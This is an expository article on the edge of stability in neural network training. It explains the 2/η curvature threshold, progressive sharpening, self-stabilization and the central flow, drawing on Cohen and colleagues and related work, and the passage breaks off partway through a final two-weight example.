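# The edge of stability in neural network training: an instability threshold and what it says about learned behavior

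## Why gradient descent has a stability threshold

The edge of stability is a regime in neural network training where the largest curvature of the training error sits close to the value at which, by textbook reasoning, training should break down. That value is 2 divided by the learning rate, which scales each step. Under gradient descent, the curvature tends to rise to about this value and then hover there, while the network's weights swing back and forth and the error keeps falling on average.

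Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) coined the name in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, where they found the same pattern across many kinds of network. The pattern looks like a natural case for bifurcation analysis, the mathematics of how a system's long-run motion changes in kind when some quantity crosses a critical value. Does that analysis really describe training, and if so, how far is an instability in a network's internal numbers from a sudden change in what the trained network does? Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, calls abrupt transitions in a model's abilities the training-time counterpart of a bifurcation. This is a much larger claim than that a network's internal numbers oscillate, and neither claim obviously supports the other.

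### Weights, loss and learning rate

A neural network turns an input (an image, say) into an output (a label) through a long chain of arithmetic. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A small network has thousands of them and a large language model has billions. The training loss L(w) is a single number measuring how badly the network with weights w does on its training examples, and the gradient ∇L(w) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent steps the other way:

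wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ)

Here t counts the steps and η is the learning rate, also called the step size.

Full-batch training computes the gradient on all the training data at every step, while mini-batch training uses a new random sample each time. Nearly everyone uses mini-batches because they require far less computation on large data sets. But the theory starts from the full-batch case because it involves no randomness, so the same starting weights always give the same path.

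The gradient descent update is an iterated map, a rule that turns one point into another and is then applied to the result. A fixed point is a point that the map leaves unchanged. For gradient descent, the fixed points are the places where the gradient is zero (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022, *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*). The bottom of a valley is one example. The learning rate doesn't change where these points are, because zero multiplied by any learning rate is still zero. It does affect whether a run can settle at one of them, which depends on whether a small displacement from the point shrinks from step to step (a stable fixed point) or grows (an unstable one).

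### The one-dimensional case

Suppose there is a single weight x and the loss is a parabola, L(x) = ½ax² + bx + c, with a > 0. The second derivative a is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as x moves. The bottom lies at x* = −b/a, and the slope at any x equals a(x − x*). A step of gradient descent subtracts η times that slope, so the error, meaning the distance from the bottom, follows

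xₜ₊₁ − x* = (1 − ηa)(xₜ − x*)

Every step multiplies the error by the same number, 1 − ηa, which does not depend on b or c. After t steps, the error is (1 − ηa)ᵗ times its starting value.

If ηa is below 1, the multiplier is between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks without changing sign and x moves down one side of the valley. If ηa is 1, x reaches the bottom in one step. If ηa is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is between −1 and 0, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands lower on the opposite side, and the error alternates in sign as it shrinks. If ηa is exactly 2, the multiplier is −1 and x jumps forever between two points at equal height. If ηa is above 2, each step lands higher on the opposite side, where the slope is steeper, so the next step is longer and the error grows without limit as it alternates in sign.

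The boundary is therefore a = 2/η. This is the stability threshold of plain gradient descent; other optimizers have their own. The threshold exists only because the steps have a finite length. If the steps become infinitely small, gradient descent turns into gradient flow, a continuous downhill motion that Farid compares to that of a heavily damped marble, which never overshoots, however steep the walls.

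### Many weights

With more than one weight, the curvature depends on the direction of travel. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, with a row and a column for each weight. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space. On a quadratic loss, moving along one of them changes the gradient only along that same direction. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature along it, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Other researchers have used "sharpness" for quantities connected with how well a network does on new data, but Cohen and colleagues use it only for the largest eigenvalue and claim no such connection.

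For a quadratic loss in many dimensions, L(w) = ½wᵀAw + bᵀw + c, the Hessian is the matrix A everywhere. If q is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue a, then qᵀA = aqᵀ, so projecting the update rule onto q replaces the matrix with the number a. Each step therefore multiplies the error along q by 1 − ηa, as in one dimension. A problem with a million weights splits into a million independent one-weight problems. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) concludes that convergence requires 0 < ηa < 2 for every eigenvalue. As the step size η grows, the largest eigenvalue breaks this condition first, and that one direction is enough to stop the run from converging.

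Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-weight quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. The threshold learning rate is 2/20 = 0.1, and they run gradient descent on either side of it, at 0.09 and 0.11. The multipliers give the size of the remaining error after ten steps:

| Learning rate | Steep direction (curvature 20): multiplier | Error after 10 steps, as a multiple of its start | Flat direction (curvature 1): multiplier | Error after 10 steps, as a multiple of its start |
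|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 6.2 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

The larger learning rate makes faster progress along the flat direction, but the run still fails because the error in the steep direction keeps growing, reaching about 80 million times its starting size after a hundred steps. This tension is why people want to work close to the threshold. By Goh's formula, the best single learning rate for a quadratic is 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest curvatures. Here that is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is just below the limit.

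Ahn and colleagues use a quadratic with sharpness 40 to show that gradient descent converges at a learning rate of 2/41 and diverges at 2/39. Divergence just past the threshold can be slow. At 2/39, the multiplier in the steep direction is only about −1.05, so the error takes about 14 steps to double. The loss can also fall at first, even as the error in the steep direction grows. In the 20-and-1 example with a learning rate of 0.11, suppose the error starts at 1 in the flat direction and 0.01 in the steep one. The loss falls from about 0.50 to 0.09 in the first ten steps, which looks like healthy training, but by step twenty it has risen to 1.5.

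Real training losses are not quadratic, but near any given set of weights a quadratic approximates them, with curvatures given by the Hessian at that point. Near a fixed point, this approximation is good enough to prove a result about convergence. Ahn and colleagues consider a region where every zero-gradient point has at least one curvature that is negative or above 2/η. They prove, under mild technical conditions, that gradient descent does not converge to any of these points, except from a set of starting weights that a random start has zero probability of hitting. So the threshold determines where a run can converge, even on a complicated loss, but the result does not describe what the run does if it cannot converge.

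### The descent lemma

A second route to the number 2/η does not assume a quadratic at all. Suppose that the curvature of the loss, in any direction and at any weights, never exceeds some constant S in size. Consider one step of gradient descent. The slope alone would lower the loss by η‖∇L‖², where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. Curvature can eat into that gain, but by no more than ½Sη²‖∇L‖². Putting the two together gives the descent lemma, which Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, state as follows: for η < 2/S,

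L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) − η(1 − ηS/2) ‖∇L(wₜ)‖²

The result is old; *The Road Taken* (2026) cites books from 1970 and 1999 for it. The result guarantees that the loss falls at every step unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/S and vanishes at η = 2/S. Because a training loss normally cannot fall below zero, the drops cannot add up to more than the starting loss, so the gradients must approach zero over time.

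If the curvature goes above 2/η, the lemma no longer guarantees that the loss will fall, but the loss doesn't have to rise. In the run that started with a steep error of 0.01, the loss fell for ten steps even though the sharpness was above the threshold the whole time.

### Why the threshold looked like a limit

For decades, people who trained networks treated 2/η as an upper limit on the largest Hessian eigenvalue. In the early 1990s, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter, in *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, proposed estimating that eigenvalue before training starts and using its inverse as the learning rate. They wrote that twice this inverse is the largest rate that ensures convergence. They tested the method on two small networks that read handwritten digits. The largest eigenvalue was between 80 and 250 for one network and between 250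 and 400 for the other, depending on the initial weights, and the predicted learning rate was very close to the best one they found by trial. They also reported that the best rate seemed to vary only slightly early in training. If that holds, one estimate at the start works for a long stretch of the run.

Most proofs that gradient descent converges use the descent lemma or a relative of it, which requires a bound on the curvature and a learning rate small enough for that bound. Theorists therefore assumed that training stays below the threshold. This assumption is reasonable in some settings. For instance, under a particular scaling of the weights, the Hessian of an extremely wide network barely changes during training, so a run that begins below the threshold stays there.

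*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how traditional analysis suggests that training works because the weights stay in a stable region, where the sharpness is at most 2/η. This argument is only guaranteed to hold for a quadratic loss, where any run above the threshold diverges. For other losses, the quadratic approximation is accurate only near the point where it was made, and an oscillation that keeps growing eventually carries the weights away from that point. What happens next depends on the shape of the loss farther away, which the threshold calculation doesn't take into account. In the measurements that Cohen and colleagues published in 2021, the sharpness rose to 2/η and training continued.

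### What a bifurcation is

Moehlis (2001), in the tutorial *Bifurcations*, loosely defines a bifurcation as a qualitative change in how a system moves as a parameter varies. For example, a fixed point may be stable at one value of the parameter and unstable at another. This parameter, called the control parameter, stays constant during a run, but an experimenter can change it between runs.

In the quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1, the learning rate is a control parameter with a critical value of 0.1. Raising it from 0.085 to 0.095 changes the multiplier in the steep direction from −0.7 to −0.9. Gradient descent then converges more slowly in that direction but still reaches the minimum. Another increase of the same size, to 0.105, makes the multiplier −1.1, and the weights move away from the minimum from almost every starting point. On a quadratic, they then have nowhere to settle. On other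 losses, they may end up alternating steadily between two states, which is why the flip bifurcation is of interest.

Actual training fits the definition less neatly. The learning rate is often constant for long stretches while the sharpness moves toward the threshold. The sharpness is a function of the weights, so it is part of the system's state rather than a parameter set from outside. Farid calls a spike in the loss a bifurcation only where someone can show a parameter crossing a stability threshold. A sweep over learning rates on a fixed quadratic clearly meets this criterion, but it is harder to decide whether a training run does when its sharpness drifts up to 2/η on its own.

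## What happens to sharpness during training

In the founding experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a small network to classify the first 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny color photographs in ten classes. The network has two hidden layers of 200 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, to the result. They used full-batch training and stopped once the network classified 99% of the images correctly.

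They ran the experiment with two losses. Squared error measures the gap between the network's ten outputs and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The choice of loss matters mostly at the end of training.

### Measuring sharpness

Writing down the full Hessian is impractical even for this network. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so the network has 656,810 weights and its Hessian has about 430 billion entries.

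Researchers therefore use Hessian-vector products. For a direction v in weight space, the product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Software can compute it without forming H by taking the gradient of a single number, ∇L · v. *PyHessian* (2019) describes how to find the largest eigenvalue from these products by power iteration. This method starts with a random v of length 1, computes Hv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. If the eigenvalues are 20 and 1, five rounds increase the first part relative to the second by a factor of 3.2 million. Once v settles, the factor by which H stretches it is the sharpness.

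According to *Taming Curvature* (2026), each Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradients. The first estimate takes many rounds because a random starting direction in a high-dimensional space is almost orthogonal to the top eigenvector. Lowell and Kastner (2024), in *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, start each later estimate from the previous eigenvector and usually need only one to three rounds. For networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues saved more time by measuring the sharpness on a tenth of the images.

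### The rise toward the threshold

Cohen and colleagues first used a learning rate of 2/600 so that they could observe the sharpness without any instability. This rate puts the threshold at 600, and the sharpness stayed below that throughout the run. With squared error, the sharpness dipped briefly and then climbed until training ended. They call this climb progressive sharpening.

Sharpness rises much more in standard image-recognition networks. Researchers measured this rise by approximating gradient flow with the Runge–Kutta method, a numerical technique for following a continuous path, and taking shorter steps where the sharpness was high. They then calculated how many steps gradient descent would need to get as far with a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below the instability threshold throughout, and compared this with a run at a much larger learning rate.

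| Network | Sharpness at the start | Highest sharpness measured | Training accuracy reached | Steps needed below the threshold | Steps at a larger learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalization | 6.4 | 2,227.6 | 99% | at least 16,622 | 329 (rate 0.16) |
| VGG without it | 0.64 | 2,461.8 | 37.1% | at least 9,876 | 355 (rate 0.16) |
| ResNet with batch normalization | 1.07 | 760.6 | 43.2% | at least 26,923 | 99 (rate 2.0) |

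Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using averages over a group of examples. The last two runs stopped early because following the continuous path required too much computation, so the sharpness might have risen further.

Anyone who trains these networks at a practical speed will reach the threshold. For the first VGG, staying below it would require a learning rate under 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009. At a learning rate of 0.16, the threshold is only 12.5, roughly double the starting sharpness, but training is 50 times faster. Even in the small tanh network, one cross-entropy run took 3,700 steps at a stable learning rate, while another took 1,000 steps at a larger one.

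### At the threshold

In another run of the small network, with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, each swing larger than the last, as they would on a quadratic. For a while the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling smoothly. The loss spiked about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed the threshold.

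The loss came back down and continued to fall unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at 200 or slightly above. On a quadratic, the loss would have kept growing. To show the difference, Cohen and colleagues replaced the real loss partway through a run with its quadratic approximation at that point. The swap made almost no difference at steps 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, before the sharpness reached the threshold. When they made the swap after that, at steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000, the run on the approximation quickly diverged while the real run made progress.

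The researchers found the same pattern in eleven small networks with different designs, each trained with both losses. It also appeared in a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) learning to predict words, although they did not train that one to completion. With squared error, the sharpness stayed just above 2/η. With cross-entropy, the gap was somewhat larger, and they could not explain why.

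Cohen and colleagues credit earlier work with finding parts of this picture. In 2018, Xing and colleagues saw full-batch gradient descent bounce between the walls of a valley while the loss fell unevenly. That same year, Wu and colleagues noticed that the sharpness at the end of full-batch training was close to 2/η, although stability only requires it to be no higher than that. Jastrzębski and colleagues reported in 2019 that sharpness first rises under mini-batch training and that larger learning rates lower its peak. When they removed all movement along the steepest direction, the sharpness rose further than usual, which is evidence that this movement holds it down. In 2020 they proposed assumptions about mini-batch training that imply the edge of stability in the full-batch case, but they did not run the full-batch experiments that would have shown it.

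### Cutting the learning rate

The sharpness might plateau at 2/η because nothing is pushing it up any more, or because the instability cancels a continuing upward pressure. To tell these apart, Cohen and colleagues trained the tanh network at a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness leveled off at about 200. At step 6,000 they cut the rate to 2/300, which raised the threshold to 300. The sharpness began to rise immediately and stopped only when it reached the new threshold.

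If training no longer tended to increase the sharpness, it would have stayed near 200 after the learning rate was cut. The result looks much more like constrained optimization, which minimizes the loss while keeping the sharpness under a cap. A constraint is active if loosening it makes the solution move, and here the sharpness rose when the cut loosened the cap. In repeat tests on a tanh network and a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filter across the whole image), with both losses, the sharpness rose each time until it reached the new threshold or training ended.

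Experiments with momentum provide further evidence, because momentum changes the threshold even when the learning rate stays the same. In Polyak's version, each step also includes a fraction β of the previous step, and the threshold becomes (2 + 2β)/η. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the threshold is 380, compared with 200 without momentum. With Nesterov's version, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights, it is about 136 for the same settings. In both cases, the sharpness rose to the optimizer's threshold, then leveled off or oscillated around it.

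Advice from the 1990s was to set the learning rate to the inverse of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues tested this by updating the rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness. The loss fell at every step, as the descent lemma guarantees, but progress was slower than with the rate fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness. The fixed rate soon became unstable, but its larger steps more than made up for the instability.

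### Divergence and the catapult effect

The learning rate determines whether sharpness rises to the threshold during training. For the VGG with batch normalization, sharpness starts at about 6.4 and would peak at 2,227.6 if nothing limited it. At learning rates below about 0.0009, sharpness never reaches the threshold. Between 0.0009 and about 0.31, it starts below the threshold and rises to it. Above 0.31, it exceeds the threshold from the first step.

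A run that starts with sharpness above 2/η can diverge, but Lewkowycz and colleagues found in 2020 that it sometimes recovers. The oscillation and the loss grow until the weights reach a region flat enough for the learning rate, and training continues from there. They named this the catapult effect. The sharpness jumps from above 2/η to below it at the start of training, whereas at the edge of stability it rises to about 2/η from below and stays close to that value for much of the run.

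Catapults and training at the edge of stability may still share a cause, since both require something in the loss to stop the growing oscillation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training at the edge could be seen as an endless series of tiny catapults. The later theory of self-stabilization provides a mechanism for this idea, in which the oscillation itself pushes the weights toward lower sharpness.

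### Where the rise is weaker or reverses

Sharpness does not always climb this far. With cross-entropy, it usually drops near the end of training. The explanation starts from an approximation to the Hessian that works well in practice. For a network with a single output h that sorts n examples into two classes,

H ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ″ᵢ ∇hᵢ ∇hᵢᵀ

Here ∇hᵢ measures how strongly the output on example i responds to each weight, and ℓ″ᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For squared error, ℓ″ is always 1. For cross-entropy it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. At p = 0.9 this is 0.09, and at p = 0.999 it is about 0.001. As the network grows more confident in its correct answers, ℓ″ shrinks toward zero, which lowers the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues measured both factors and found that the outputs kept growing more sensitive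 to the weights even while the sharpness fell.

Wider networks also generally sharpened less in tests with hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units, which fits the theory that the Hessian of an extremely wide network barely changes during training. Networks with one hidden layer sharpened less than networks with four, and networks trained on fewer images or easier tasks sharpened less too. In a toy problem, a small network learned to reproduce a wavy curve from 20 points, and its sharpness grew by a factor of 1.2 for a cubic curve, 3.2 for a quartic and 63.5 for a quintic. For the easiest problems, it may be practical to use a learning rate small enough that the sharpness never reaches the threshold.

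Sharpness falls in a few exceptional cases. In some networks that combined batch normalization with squared error, it started very high, dropped as soon as training began, and never recovered. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that in adversarial training, where the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it, sharpness rises at first and then oscillates with a downward trend.

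### How little the optimizer matters below the threshold

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) asked how much of the path to the threshold depends on the optimizer. They trained the same network from the same starting weights with ten optimizers, which differed in how they combined past gradients. For each optimizer, they swept the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ upward. Each run lasted 200,000 steps on CIFAR-10, with mini-batches of 4,096 images.

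With momentum of 0.9, a steady gradient builds up until each step is ten times as long as it would be without momentum. To compare optimizers fairly, Lee and Lee therefore multiply each learning rate by the optimizer's long-run amplification to get an effective learning rate. After this correction, the loss and sharpness curves of all ten optimizers almost coincide until they approach the threshold.

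The optimizers' paths separate at the edge of stability because each optimizer has its own threshold. At an effective rate h, plain gradient descent becomes unstable at a sharpness of 2/h, while gradient descent with Polyak momentum of 0.9 remains stable up to 38/h. In the simplest network tested, plain gradient descent reached the edge at an effective rate of 0.003 and the Polyak version at 0.05. Gradient descent with Nesterov momentum of 0.9 followed almost the same path as the Polyak version, then left it at a lower sharpness.

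Some of this overlap is expected, because any of these optimizers approximates gradient flow if the steps are short enough, and at the smallest learning rates the loss barely fell. The overlap at medium learning rates is more informative, because the curves still nearly coincide while the loss falls quickly and the sharpness climbs. The pattern held for a convolutional network and a small image Transformer, although the curve had a different shape for each. But all the runs used one data set, and none of the optimizers gave each weight its own step size, as Adam does.

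Training runs with matching curves can also have different weights. For many networks, Cohen and colleagues found that gradient descent stayed very close to the gradient flow path until the sharpness reached 2/η. Their Transformer trained to predict words left that path from the beginning, but its sharpness still rose.

### Why sharpness rises

If changing the optimizer hardly affects the rise in sharpness, the cause of the rise probably lies in the network, the loss and the data. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) states that a gradient step raises the sharpness S when −∇L · ∇S is positive, meaning that the direction that lowers the loss also increases the sharpness. This is correct for small steps but does not explain why lowering the loss so often raises the sharpness.

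A network with two weights shows one way sharpness can rise during training. Its output is the product xy, the target is 4 and the loss is ½(xy − 4)². If both weights start at 0.5, they have to grow to 2 to fit the target. As they grow, the output becomes more sensitive to each of them, since a small change in x changes the output by y times as much. Under gradient flow, the sharpness starts at 3.75, dips to 2 and then climbs to 8. If both weights start at 3 instead, they have to shrink, and the sharpness falls from 23 to 8.

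Sharpness also depends on the starting weights in the more general solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), where small initial weights lead to sharpening and large ones to flattening. In *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) connect the size of the weights to the dip in sharpness that often comes before the climb. They study linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another. With two layers and suitably standardized inputs, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues depends directly on the size of the weights, which first shrink as the outputs align with the labels and later grow. In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the sum of the eigenvalues and the squared size of the weights rose and fell closely together. However, sharpness is only the largest eigenvalue, and a few large eigenvalues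 can behave differently from the sum.

Singh and colleagues also dispute two of the exceptions. In their theory, the sharpness of a fitted network doesn't depend on the number of training examples, and it is higher when one class makes up most of the data, even though that task should be easier. But the predicted link with class proportions failed as soon as they used raw images instead of standardized inputs. For ordinary image data, the direct measurements by Cohen and colleagues are the better guide.

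Lowell and Kastner propose that sharpness rises because the Jacobians of the network's layers become aligned. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. Suppose that two layers each amplify one direction tenfold and shrink all the others. The total amplification is a hundredfold if the first layer's amplified output points in the direction that the second layer amplifies, but little comes through if it points in a direction that the second layer shrinks. They argue that training rotates the layers toward alignment, which makes the network's outputs much more sensitive to its early layers.

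To test this, they trained 368 six-layer networks on images, heart recordings and sentences, using a solver that followed gradient flow without reaching the edge of stability. The sharpness rose by up to 5.45 times. They split the sharpness into factors and tracked each one. Alignment grew by as much as 29 times, the combined strength of the individual layers by at most 3.9 times, and no other factor by more than about 2.1 times. Peak alignment also increased with the size of the data set, as Cohen and colleagues found for sharpness.

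This is good evidence that alignment accompanies sharpening in these networks. The word "caused" in the title is harder to justify, because Lowell and Kastner never trained a network while holding its alignment fixed. Instead, they calculated what would have happened if alignment had stayed at its early level. Their bound guarantees stability for cross-entropy only at learning rates below 0.0006, while the tanh network in the founding experiment used 0.01. They also do not explain why gradient descent aligns the layers.

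Sharpness can also rise through the loss function. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that sharpness climbs past 2/η in a tiny network, for particular learning rates and starting weights. It rises because training moves some of the network's predictions closer to the boundary between the classes, where p is near one half and p(1 − p) is largest. This is the reverse of what lowers sharpness late in cross-entropy training. Mini-batch training can raise sharpness too. In the model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, uneven noise in the labels raises it even at vanishingly small learning rates. The effect disappears in full-batch training, so it can't explain the founding experiment.

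There are therefore several proven or plausible ways for sharpness to rise, and more than one may operate in the same network. None of these accounts predicts the 350-fold increase in the VGG, or how far a given network will sharpen on given data. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, still lists the mechanism behind progressive sharpening as unresolved.

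## Why training at the threshold does not diverge

On a quadratic loss, an oscillation that begins to grow keeps growing, but in a neural network the growing oscillation also moves the weights toward regions of lower curvature, where the oscillation shrinks again. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) worked out this feedback in *Self-Stabilization*. They take progressive sharpening as given and explain what happens once the sharpness reaches 2/η.

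### How an oscillation lowers the sharpness

We can picture the weights in a long valley that narrows as its floor slopes gently down, so moving down the floor lowers the loss and raises the sharpness. The top eigenvector u points straight across the valley. The weights are at w̄ + xu, where w̄ is a point on the floor and x is the distance from it in the direction u.

The loss at that point is higher than on the floor by about ½Sx², where S is the sharpness. On a quadratic loss, S is the same everywhere. In this valley S depends on w̄, and the same x puts the weights less far up the wall where the valley is wider. The gradient on the wall therefore has a part that points along the valley, toward the narrow end. Differentiating ½Sx² while keeping x fixed gives that part, and the whole gradient is

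∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

Here ∇L(w̄) is the slope of the valley floor, and xSu sends the weights back across the valley, which produces the oscillation. The term ½x²∇S comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. Gradient descent subtracts this term, so every step from a wall includes a small step toward lower sharpness. Because x is squared, these small steps go in the same direction on both walls instead of cancelling, and they become four times as large when the oscillation doubles in width.

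The result is a cycle. Sharpening raises S above 2/η, and the oscillation starts to grow. At first the oscillation has a negligible effect on S, but eventually it lowers S faster than sharpening raises it. The oscillation keeps growing until S falls back below 2/η. Then it shrinks, its effect on S fades, and sharpening raises S again.

### The cycle in two equations

Damian and colleagues reduce the cycle to two quantities, the displacement x and the excess sharpness s = S − 2/η. Two constants describe the valley. The sharpening rate α = −∇L · ∇S measures how strongly the downhill direction raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how quickly the sharpness changes from place to place. Then

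xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηsₜ) xₜ

sₜ₊₁ ≈ sₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²)

The equation for x is the same one-dimensional rule with S = 2/η + s, which makes the multiplier 1 − ηS equal to −(1 + ηs). In the equation for s, the slope of the floor adds ηα to the sharpness at every step, while the oscillation removes ½ηβx².

Suppose, for example, that η = 0.3, α = 0.01 and β = 1, so the threshold is 6.67, and that the oscillation has a size of 0.01 when the sharpness crosses it. The sharpness keeps rising by about 0.003 per step. After about 80 steps the oscillation reaches 0.14, which is √(2α/β), the size at which its push exactly balances the sharpening. The sharpness peaks there at about 6.87. It then starts to fall but is still above the threshold, so the oscillation keeps growing, to about 0.38, where its push is seven times as strong as the sharpening. The sharpness drops to about 6.46, the oscillation decays to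 0.01, and the cycle starts over. The rise takes about 155 steps and the fall about 45, so a plot of the sharpness has a sawtooth shape.

If the oscillation is smaller when the sharpness crosses the threshold, the cycle that follows has larger swings, because the sharpness climbs for longer before the oscillation is large enough to counteract it. Reducing the oscillation's starting size from 0.01 to 0.0001 increases the sharpness's overshoot from 0.21 to 0.37.

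If the oscillation has size √(2α/β) exactly when the sharpness is 2/η, neither changes from one cycle to the next. The weights alternate between two fixed distances from the floor, a motion that a flip bifurcation can create. From any other start, the solution to the continuous-time version of these equations follows a closed loop forever. After a change of variables, these are the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey. In experiments on real networks by Damian and colleagues, however, the loops shrank and training settled into the steady alternation after a few cycles.

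### Gradient descent under a cap

The feedback controls movement across the valley and along ∇S, while the weights keep moving downhill in all other directions. Damian and colleagues show that, apart from the oscillation, gradient descent therefore follows the path it would take if it minimized the loss with the sharpness constrained to at most 2/η. To compute that path, they take an ordinary gradient step and then move to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along u.

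The original experiments had already suggested such a cap, since cutting the learning rate let the sharpness rise. The constrained path also explains how the loss can spike and still fall over time. The loss on the constrained path falls steadily, and the loss of the real run exceeds it by about x²/η, so the real loss spikes whenever the oscillation is wide.

The proof assumes that sharpening continues along the path, that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, and that the fourth derivatives of the loss are not too large, along with several milder conditions. It covers on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, which is the same order as the length of one cycle. So it does not prove that a run stays close to the constrained path from the first crossing to the end of training.

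For longer stretches of training, the evidence is experimental. Damian and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small Transformer on a sentiment-classification dataset, all with squared error. Once gradient descent became unstable, they computed the constrained path separately and used it to predict the real run's loss, sharpness and distance from that path. The predictions tracked the measured values. Gradient descent stayed near the constrained path and moved steadily away from gradient flow.

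They stopped each run when the second-largest eigenvalue reached 1.9/η, so these results apply only to the part of training when one direction is unstable. A ResNet and several networks trained with logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) violated the condition on fourth derivatives. For these networks, they replaced the parabola across the valley with the measured shape of the loss, and the corrected equations tracked training in every setting they tried.

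The correction also gives a reason why sharpness settles noticeably above 2/η under cross-entropy, which the founding paper left unexplained. Sharpness settles above 2/η if the walls rise faster than a parabola, and below it if they rise more slowly. In these experiments the walls usually rose more slowly than a parabola early in training and faster than one later.

### The central flow

A network rarely stays with only one unstable direction. Other eigenvalues rise to the threshold too, and the weights then oscillate in several directions that affect one another. With k such directions, the equations involve on the order of k² interacting quantities, and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore model the average position of the weights instead of predicting each swing. Their central flow is a differential equation for this average, taken over a stretch of training long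 enough to smooth out the oscillation.

With one unstable direction, the derivation starts from the gradient on the wall. The average of x is zero, so the term xSu disappears. The average of x² is not zero. If σ² denotes this average, which is the variance of the oscillation, then

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where one unit of time corresponds to one step of gradient descent. The variance is still unknown. To find it, Cohen and colleagues use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Along this flow the sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½βσ²), and the only variance that makes the rate zero is σ² = 2α/β. This is the square of the steady oscillation size in the two coupled equations. Below the threshold, the variance is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow.

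When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². It must stop these eigenvalues from rising further, involve only the directions at the threshold, and give no direction a negative variance. Only one matrix meets these requirements, and finding it requires solving a small optimization problem at each step.

The flow predicts that the time-averaged loss of the real run will equal the loss on the flow plus the total variance divided by η. In one run, which trained a small image Transformer with η = 0.01, the first eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 around step 2,900 and the second around step 3,600. During a stretch with three eigenvalues at the threshold, the predicted variance in each of the three directions matched the measured variance, although the individual swings looked erratic.

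Cohen and colleagues tested six kinds of network, three on images and three on a synthetic sorting task, with both squared error and cross-entropy. They started the central flow and gradient descent from the same weights, then ran them separately. The two generally stayed close together, much closer than gradient descent was to gradient flow, and gave similar outputs, which is stronger evidence than a matching loss curve.

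The loss along the central flow never rises, so it gives a smooth measure of progress even when the actual training loss spikes. The flow also separates two effects of the learning rate. A higher rate moves training faster along its path, but it also lowers the cap on sharpness, which changes the path.

The approximation has several limits:

- It is expensive. Each step requires new estimates of the top eigenvectors and of how their eigenvalues change, so Cohen and colleagues could run it only for small networks on small data sets.
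- It loses accuracy as the learning rate grows. In one convolutional network, the predicted loss curve still matched at the highest of three rates, but the output on a test image was visibly different.
- It is often less accurate with cross-entropy, where large spikes and a poor fit of the cubic approximation are more common. Cohen and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this.
- It often fails for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink there. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers changed a smooth unit into a ReLU.

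It also applies only to full-batch training without momentum, and the derivation is not rigorous.

The central flow's most important limitation in explaining why training does not diverge is that it assumes this stability. Cohen and colleagues chose its variance to keep the sharpness at 2/η. At very high learning rates, real runs that start below the threshold sometimes diverge mid-training, but the central flow never does. It describes where training goes if the feedback works, so explaining the feedback itself requires returning to the coupled equations.

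### Three timescales in one example

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looked for conditions under which the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent. The answer is a valley whose floor is nearly flat compared with its walls. The simplest example has two weights and the loss

L(x, y) = ½(y + ζx)x² − ε(x + y)
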